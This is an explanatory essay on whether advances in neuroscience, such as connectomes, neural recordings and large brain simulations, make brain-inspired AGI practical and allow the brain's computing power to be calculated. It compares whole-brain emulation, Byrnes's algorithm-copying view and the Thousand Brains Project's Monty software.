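# Brain-inspired AGI, advances in neuroscience, and estimates of the brain's computing power

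## What is being asked, and the neuroscience and computing behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Brain-inspired AGI is AGI whose design is based, closely or loosely, on the brain. The idea is as old as AI research, and it has drawn new attention because neuroscientists can now map the wiring of an entire insect brain down to individual synapses.

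Discussions of the subject tend to conflate two claims, that progress in neuroscience will make brain-inspired AGI practical and that it will turn guesses about the brain's computing power into calculations. Either could be true without the other. Researchers might discover how the cortex learns and build AGI on that discovery without agreeing on a figure for the brain's computing power. Or they might have an exact figure, and so know how large a computer to buy, but not know what to run on it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) warns that even if his best guesses are right, AI as capable as the brain will not necessarily arrive soon.

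### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At the far end, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. This junction is called a synapse, and modellers often summarise its effect in one number, the synaptic weight.

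Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity and think it plays a large part in learning and memory. Neurons also change their own responsiveness, grow new synapses and lose old ones. As Etter (2025) points out in *The brain as a blueprint*, nobody yet knows the precise rule by which the brain adjusts its synapses. This is a large gap for anyone who hopes to copy how the brain learns.

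The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, as Gawrylewski reports in *The brain, solved* in Scientific American. The neuron count is less well supported than its wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. The one other whole-brain count he found used the same technique on five elderly women and gave an average between 61 and 73 billion, a difference nobody has explained.

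This matters little for an estimate of computing power, because the highest of those figures is only about 1.6 times the lowest. Synapse counts are less certain, and Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spans a factor of ten. Firing rates are less certain still. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals suggest that most fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Energy also limits the average rate. Carlsmith cites Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, though the experts he consulted tended to assume 1 to 10.

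Neurons also communicate by means other than spikes and chemical synapses. Some pass current directly to each other through gap junctions, also called electrical synapses. Others release neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells. The brain also holds about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, and some of these, the glia, may do more than upkeep.

### What a connectome records and what it leaves out

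A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers make one. They preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors.

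Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has had one since 1986. The adult fruit fly now has several. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male's brain and central nervous system from Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners. The map covers 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain.

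These maps contain the wiring and the synapse counts, and researchers can predict from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron uses. Modellers still have to supply the physiological parameters, which *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) lists as how excitable each type of cell is, how strong a synapse is per contact, how fast cells integrate their inputs, and how fast plasticity runs. They often choose these values by adjusting them until the model performs its task.

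In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a female fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons. They took every physiological parameter from an earlier published model and at first adjusted nothing, to see what would fail. They then stimulated pathways whose role in the living fly is known, including the one for the escape jump. In the fly, looming objects excite a neuron called the giant fiber, which excites the motor neuron for the jump. The simulated giant fiber spiked as it should, but the motor neuron stayed silent. The connectome contains only 13 chemical synapses between the two, half a percent of the motor neuron's input, whereas in the living fly gap junctions help carry the signal. When the team added a connection by hand to represent the gap junctions, the motor neuron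 fired.

A different failure came from the lack of background activity. The neuron DNa02 turns a walking fly by shortening the strides of the legs on its own side. In an otherwise silent network, there are no strides to shorten. When the team fed random input to every neuron, the expected suppression appeared but fell just short of the threshold they had set beforehand. The team could recognise both faults because physiologists already knew what the fly does. Nobody knows what task most circuits in a human brain perform, so a similar fault there could easily go unnoticed.

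### FLOP/s, and running a system versus training it

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed, while FLOP alone measures the total number of operations. Carlsmith gives two examples of hardware from 2020: a V100 graphics chip, which ran at about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which ran at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s and cost $1 billion. His preferred range for the human brain is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, so the V100 fell within it and Fugaku exceeded it.

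That range is an estimate of sufficient compute, meaning enough to do the job given the right software. The minimum may be far lower. Carlsmith compares this to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one, so they count its bricks. If it has 100,000, they know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a cleverer builder could manage with 20,000.

Memory and the links between chips limit models of mammal brains more than arithmetic speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a whole mouse brain needs around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can deliver. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip they use for comparison has 288 gigabytes.

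Most brain-based figures are estimates of the computing power needed to run a finished system. An AI system built by machine learning also has to be trained, which means running it many times on examples and adjusting it. Training can take far more computation than a single run. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label one picture and took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, played nearly five million games against itself in training. So a laboratory with a computer fast enough to run a human-level system might still be far from able to produce one.

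### Marr's levels and the meanings of "brain-inspired"

The vision scientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be studied at three levels, and illustrated them with a cash register, an example described in an Edinburgh course page, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational level covers what the register computes and why, which here means addition and its rules, such as that adding zero changes nothing. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, which is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, here wires and transistors. A shopkeeper with a pencil can follow the same procedure without transistors, and a binary register reaches the same total by a different procedure.

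"Brain-inspired" can mean copying at any of these levels, and the word covers at least three quite different projects.

The most literal approach is brain emulation, which starts from the implementation and builds a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes at a stated level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), still the standard roadmap, assumes that builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but would not need to know why the whole brain is intelligent. It is not yet known how detailed the copy must be. The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules to quantum interactions. Most of the experts at the workshop behind it guessed that the required level lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and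 models that also track concentrations of chemicals inside the cell.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and let f be the rule that turns that state and the incoming signals I into the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The brain's output is a function of its state. A computer model has its own state X and rule F. It is a simulation if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could match one moment for moment. In practice, Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an emulation behave as the original might have done.

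Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. But AGI does not need to be faithful to a particular person or to biology, provided the system can do the work. Emulation is attractive as a route to AGI because it might succeed without a theory of intelligence.

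A different approach is to copy the brain's algorithms. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review led from DeepMind, focuses on Marr's upper two levels: the algorithms, architectures, functions and representations that the brain uses. It treats biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. This approach does require understanding, because researchers have to work out an algorithm before they can code it.

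Borrowing a general principle is an even looser form of brain inspiration. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) gives two examples. One is pruning, in which engineers delete a network's least important connections, much as the growing brain removes weak synapses. The other is reinforcement learning, which came out of research on how animals learn from reward. Deep learning as a whole also belongs in this category. Etter says it borrows several ideas from the brain, including the neuron as a unit of information transfer, but notes that standard models correct their errors in a biologically implausible way. A system can therefore resemble the brain in some respects but not others. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists several features for which researchers have called a model brain-like, including its division into modules, its built-in assumptions and the way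 it learns.

Advances in neuroscience matter much more to some of these projects than to others. An emulation uses a connectome directly, and counting the connectome's parts gives at least a starting point for estimating the computing power required. Researchers looking for the brain's algorithm can use a connectome for clues, but the computing power they need depends on what the algorithm turns out to be. Researchers who borrow a principle from the brain may never need a connectome, and the computing power their system uses need not be related to the brain's.

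### What "practical" means, and four views

"Practical" is just as ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means possible. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if the brain's activity is computable, a computer can in principle reproduce it, but they add that this does not make the computation feasible. "Practical" can also mean affordable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a larval fish. Even an affordable method may not be worth using if another technology achieves the same goal first, and the 2008 roadmap named AI as one that might overtake emulation.

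Four views of the subject recur. The most hopeful is that once neuroscience has mapped the brain in detail, researchers can calculate its computation from its parts and build brain-inspired AGI. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that full-scale connectomes and better recordings of neural activity have brought "true brain-inspired algorithms" close. Others hold that the brain's algorithms are worth copying but that most of its biological mechanisms can be left out. A third group thinks AI does not need neuroscience. Near the start of the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 159 Chris Summerfield*, a speaker remarks that newer entrants to machine learning doubt the field ever learned anything from the brain. A fourth group objects that estimating the brain's hardware does little to help predict when AI will match the brain, because the software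 may be the hard part.

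## The case for mapping the brain and calculating from the map

The most hopeful of the four views starts from the fact that a physical organ, the brain, already produces human-level intelligence. The brain works through the interaction of its cells, which researchers can count, trace and probe. If they list every part and work out how each one responds to its inputs, a computer that simulates all the parts together should behave as the whole brain does. The computing power it needs is the total needed to simulate each part. This method doesn't require anyone to define intelligence or explain why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is.

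Sandberg and Bostrom set out this argument at length in their 2008 roadmap. One of their examples is synchronised rhythms of neural activity, which may help the brain bind concepts together. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a model that gets those properties right will produce the rhythms, even if its builders don't know about them. The approach also has a clear measure of progress. Sandberg and Bostrom write that AI researchers in 2008 had no way to tell how far they were from success, whereas people building an emulation can count the neurons they have traced and the synapses they can update per second.

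The argument assumes that any part of brain activity a computer cannot compute makes no difference to behaviour, and that researchers can model the individual components accurately. The assumption most open to doubt is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on its smallest details. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits and logic operations, without modelling the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. Modellers can ignore everything below some level of detail if the brain is like the computer, but Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if it is like the fluid.

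Sandberg and Bostrom mention one awkward finding, that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This shows that a model may need individual neurons, but not that it needs individual molecules. The two cut-offs for detail that they consider most likely are both below the level of a neuron. A modeller might replace the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its effect on signals, or replace separate molecules with their concentrations.

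They also qualify the claim that no theory is necessary. Builders need some understanding of brain function to decide which data to collect and to recognise when a model is wrong. But AGI need not copy any particular person, so builders could pool data from many brains.

### What each level of detail would cost

The computing power a model needs is the number of its parts multiplied by the operations each update takes and the number of updates per second. One kind of model divides every neuron into small segments, called compartments, and tracks the electrical state of each. For this model, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which comes to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. They made similar estimates for most of the eleven levels on their ladder. The last column gives the earliest date at which they expected $1 million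 to buy a fast enough supercomputer, if prices kept falling as they had until 2008.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | 0.00003 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 |
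| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in compartments | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2048 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2052 |
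| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

Most of the experts at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. Even this narrower range spans a factor of ten million, and all of it lies above the 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> that Carlsmith prefers. The dates also depend heavily on the assumed price trend. If Sandberg and Bostrom use the slower trend for ordinary computers, level 4 moves from 2019 to 2042 and level 5 from 2033 to 2068.

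Errors in the arithmetic matter much less than the choice of level. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10<sup>15</sup> connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10<sup>19</sup>, not the 10<sup>18</sup> in their table. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the 10<sup>18</sup> figure. But Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a factor of ten shifts the date by only about five years. Schons's 2026 essay, *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives a similar figure. It allows one to ten million operations a second for a simple model neuron, or roughly 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> for 86 billion neurons. So once modellers agree on a level, they can calculate the computing power to within a factor of ten or so, but they cannot use the calculation to choose the level.

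### Recording what neurons do

A model also needs realistic values for how each neuron responds, and the direct way to get them is to record neurons' activity in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that by September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers had come closest with the transparent larval zebrafish, recording about 80% of its brain, and had recorded about half the neurons in the roundworm. The fish recordings rely on calcium imaging, in which genetically altered neurons glow when active. The recordings capture one to four images a second, which is too slow to pick out individual spikes.

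The record for mice is about a million neurons, sampled twice a second. Schons calculates that a full recording would mean sampling all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, or 14 billion measurements a second. The record of two million a second is 7,000 times too few. Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008 on a similar measure, but another hundredfold gain would not be enough. Larger gains face a physical obstacle because brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can make out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a human. During brain surgery on human patients, researchers have recorded about 100 neurons at a time, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

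Supporters of mapping hope to get round this by inferring what a neuron does from its structure, which they can examine in dead tissue for as long as they like. Some evidence suggests this can work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an experiment by Holler and colleagues, who measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), describes a success with a whole circuit. Researchers used the fly's wiring to sort a class of visual neurons, called Dm3, into three subtypes and predicted from the connections alone that these subtypes help the fly see shapes and edges. Later recordings in living flies confirmed the prediction.

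To apply this to a whole mammal brain, researchers would need general rules that link structure to function. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can record neural activity and map the connectome in the same animal, and then use them on mice and humans. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has begun with a larval zebrafish. They recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it responded to moving patterns and other images, then preserved and scanned its brain. Schons puts the project's cost at more than $10 million since 2019. He calls inferring activity from structure speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

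### Tracing the wiring

Researchers have made far more progress with wiring than with activity. They now have complete maps of the brain and nerve cord of both male and female flies. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, the fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm and 7,000 times as many synapses. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, which is only a slightly larger increase. But going from worm to fly took nearly 40 years, and mouse neurons are bigger and have more branches. Schons reports that checking a fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

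Proofreading therefore makes up most of the cost. The fall from $16,500 to about $100 per neuron applies to small animals. For the mouse, Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion ($100 to $300 per neuron). The whole project would take up to 17 years.

Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, thanks to three recent advances. The first is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells and pulls it apart evenly, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. The second comes from E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory that gives each neuron its own combination of protein labels. If software loses track of a neuron's thin fibre, it can find the fibre again by its labels. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google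 program that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and uses a neural network to reject shapes that no real neuron would have. On high-quality images, it made proofreading 84 times as fast.

The new estimate is still optimistic. It works out to about $1.40 per neuron, while Schons puts the current cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. An 84-fold improvement would cut that to $12, or more than $800 million for the whole brain. Simpler neurons should cost less to check, and E11 Bio's labels may save more, but E11 Bio has not yet tried them on anything close to a whole brain. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems easier to defend.

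Current projects are much smaller. Two American teams, one led by Harvard and the other by the Allen Institute in Seattle, each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain. The Allen team plans to image its portion in five years using two electron microscopes that each scan with 91 beams. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would require 40 to 50 such machines.

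Imaging a human brain would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade. The uncompressed images would fill at least two zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, although compression can shrink such data up to 128-fold. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. Schons also suggests that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. That cost is hard to reconcile with the higher estimate for the connectome unless mapping becomes cheaper still. Schons admits that the emulation could cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer.

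### The largest simulations

Researchers have already run models the size of a human brain without a human connectome. In the largest that Zanichelli and colleagues found, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs). They used the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and spikes when it reaches a threshold. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, divided into blocks three millimetres wide. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons says is five to ten times too few.

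Lu and colleagues then adjusted the model until its activity resembled fMRI scans of a person looking at and rating pictures. The correlation with the scans was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. This is weak evidence that the model's individual neurons behave like real ones, because the team tuned the model to match the scans and fMRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

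Other large models make different compromises. Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, on Japan's K supercomputer. They assigned connections using statistical distributions, with parameters from anatomical studies. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes, but it ran 578 times slower than real time. The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex has only 4.2 million neurons, but they are far more detailed, each divided into many compartments. The project's researchers estimated the wiring with software that connected cells whose branches passed close together, then deleted connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. Fly models with real wiring can reproduce some of the fly's feeding and grooming responses. Nobody has yet combined real wiring with detailed neurons at human scale.

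### Why memory and communication limit these models

Lu and colleagues' model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, mainly because of communication between the chips, according to Schons. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about once every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. The arithmetic for a synapse is simple, but for each update the computer has to read the synapse's current state from memory and write back the new one. A large model also has to run on many chips. When a neuron on one chip spikes, the signal has to reach the neuron's targets on other chips, so processors spend much of their time waiting.

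Newer hardware has made this imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. Memory capacity is also a problem. Lu and colleagues' chips had 16 gigabytes each, or about 224 terabytes in total. Schons estimates that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes even with simple neurons, and that the roughly 20,000 current GPUs required would still spend most of their time moving data.

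Programmers can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Most neurons are silent most of the time, so Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point machine works this way and can hold up to 1.15 billion model neurons. The method helps less when many neurons fire at once, and it suits detailed models poorly because their voltages change continuously. Two programs can model the same brain at the same level of detail and need very different numbers of operations, so any estimate of the brain's computing power calculated from its parts also depends on the program.

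Better hardware would not settle which details to include, and Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows. They therefore call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and note that the estimates in the 2008 roadmap range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s. They make their own estimates for two models, one with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and one with five-compartment neurons whose synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Both models leave out neuromodulators, glia and all lasting changes to synapses, so neither could form new memories. That may be acceptable in a study of a fly's reflexes, but it is a serious omission for AGI, which would have to learn.

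Zanichelli and colleagues want to settle the question by experiment, building models of small animals and checking which details make the models more like the living animals. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a test that would also cover memory, in which researchers train an insect or a snail, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to.

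## The case for copying the brain's algorithms without its mechanisms

Emulation is demanding because it copies the brain's parts. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks AGI needs almost none of them. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he uses "brain-inspired AGI" to mean a system that copies or reinvents the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures but leaves out low-level details such as spikes. He doubts that neuroscientists will explain even the simplest worm's nervous system at the level of its parts in the foreseeable future, but he doesn't think anyone needs that explanation to build AGI.

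Byrnes observes that evolution can produce systems nobody can disentangle, and the brain is probably full of them. Much of this detail serves particular innate behaviours, which an AGI doesn't need. Human intelligence, he argues, comes mainly from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns. Because the same machinery handles chemistry and chess, which natural selection never prepared anyone for, it can't be a collection of special-purpose tricks, and its algorithm should be comparatively simple. An engineer who works out that algorithm can write it as ordinary code and ignore the rest.

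### A circuit that nobody designed

Byrnes's best example of an inscrutable system is an electronic circuit. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set out to produce a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 logic cells on a reprogrammable chip. The task would be trivial with a clock, but he didn't provide one. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond.

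Thompson left the design to a program that imitates natural selection. It generated 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that configure the cells, tried each on the real chip, and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then made the next 50 from the higher-scoring settings, recombining some and making random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

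To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze as many as he could without affecting performance. Only 32 had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. One was crucial even though its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also began to make errors outside the 10°C range in which it had evolved, and its score fell by 7% when he loaded it onto another part of the same chip.

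Byrnes slightly overstates the story. He writes that the circuit ran differently on nominally identical chips and that Thompson didn't try to explain it. In the 1997 paper, Thompson had only planned tests on other chips, and freezing the cells was a partial attempt to explain the circuit. But the circuit also supports the rest of Byrnes's argument, because anyone who needs to tell the two tones apart can use a clock and a counter without knowing what the stray cells do.

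Byrnes expects many such oddities in the brain, because a neuron has more physical properties than a logic gate for evolution to exploit. He points out that a dendrite, for example, is also a spring. His argument depends only on some of the brain's mechanisms staying obscure in practice, not on their being impossible to explain.

### From mechanism to function

His main biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works. Its function is to produce a rhythm, which Byrnes says he could do in one line of Python. He argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and then write code that does the same. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar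 argument about signal processors.

The examples are easier cases than the cortex because Thompson chose his circuit's task and physiologists can record the ganglion's rhythm directly. Nobody has a specification for a patch of human prefrontal cortex. An engineer would have to find out what it contributes before replacing it with code, and that could require much of the research that Byrnes hopes to avoid.

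Byrnes answers that the cortex as a whole has a known job, which is to predict what will happen and choose actions that bring reward. Any trick it uses must help with that job, perhaps by making predictions more accurate or searches more efficient. Researchers therefore know what sort of explanation to look for, but they still have to find the algorithm. Byrnes admits to a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, and that AGI could follow within a few decades. Many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean explaining every calculation and how the cells carry it out, and he agrees that this would take centuries.

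He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which control innate responses. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499. Natural selection would favour it, but there would be no simple explanation of what it was for.

Byrnes also doesn't think AGI will need chips that imitate spiking neurons. When a reader argued that such chips would be essential for efficiency, he replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost more than his local minimum wage.

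### Why a worm might be harder to understand than a person

Byrnes expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons, though he admits this sounds weird. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be a side effect of something else, or might help the worm in a situation that arises once every five generations. An observer has no good way to tell which. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a known set of abilities, such as holding a conversation and inventing technology.

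One commenter objected that Byrnes was using two standards of understanding, asking only for the algorithms behind certain human abilities but for every detail of the worm that might affect its survival. If the standards were swapped, the commenter argued, explaining how a worm finds food and avoids predators would look feasible, and explaining how every quirk of a human nervous system affects reproduction would look hopeless. Byrnes agreed that the human nervous system is far harder to understand by any single standard and added a clarification to his post.

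The comparison shows the benefit of choosing a narrow target, but it isn't evidence that the human brain is simple. Someone building AGI can leave out whatever doesn't contribute to intellectual work, while someone emulating a brain has to include details in case they matter. How much easier this makes building AGI depends on how much of the brain can be left out.

### The learning and steering subsystems

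Byrnes has since developed his distinction between the cortex and the older regions into a theory of the whole brain, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains clearly. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem produces little of use at birth but gradually builds a model of the world and learns to plan. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies reflexes, drives and the signals that train the learning subsystem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that squirrels and people can have similar learning algorithms yet learn very different things because their steering subsystems reward them for different things.

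Any such theory has to explain how fixed instincts can respond to ideas that did not exist when those instincts evolved. A scientist may feel ashamed of a mistake made in front of an admired colleague, but no gene specifies what a colleague is. Byrnes proposes that hundreds or thousands of brain circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

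Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects signs of mild danger but is otherwise safe, as when a playmate tickles it. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict the laughter. Connections that improve the prediction persist, and the others weaken. Over time the assessor starts responding to learned patterns, such as a joke or an awkward silence, which can then trigger the same innate reaction.

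Some evidence supports parts of this theory. Researchers have found circuits for laughter-like responses in tickled rats, and circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different training signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings make it plausible that brains use many specialised training signals, but they don't establish that Thought Assessors exist. Asterisk describes the theory's details as far from validated.

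Anyone building an AGI this way would still need the cortex's learning algorithm and at least a simple set of innate rewards. The theory's division of labour comes from neuroscience, but neuroscientists have not yet worked out the algorithm or the rewards, and Asterisk reports no working system based on the theory. Byrnes expects AI researchers to converge on a similar design because he doubts that large language models will reach general intelligence. If they do, the theory will be less useful for AI.

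### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has a working first implementation, software called Monty after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The project builds on Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. Hawkins adds that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its sensor is as it moves over them. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes the project's motivation and its design, in which columns store what they sense at locations in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object.

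Monty contains software modules that stand in for columns and work without simulated spiking neurons. Each module receives input from one small patch of an object's surface and keeps a list of hypotheses about the object's identity, its orientation and the sensor's location on it. When the sensor moves, each hypothesis implies a new location on the object and what the sensor should find there. If the sensor meets a handle where a mug's handle would be, the mug hypothesis gains evidence and the soup-can hypothesis loses it. Several modules can pool their evidence and so need fewer movements.

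Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects.

| Test condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% |
| Added sensor noise | 95.1% |
| New orientations | 93.0% |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% |

The last result suggests that Monty relies mainly on shape, as people do. It also learns from very few examples. After one view of each object, it was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer (a standard type of neural network) trained from scratch. When the team taught it the objects one at a time, it remembered the earlier ones, while a transformer pretrained on 14 million images forgot them.

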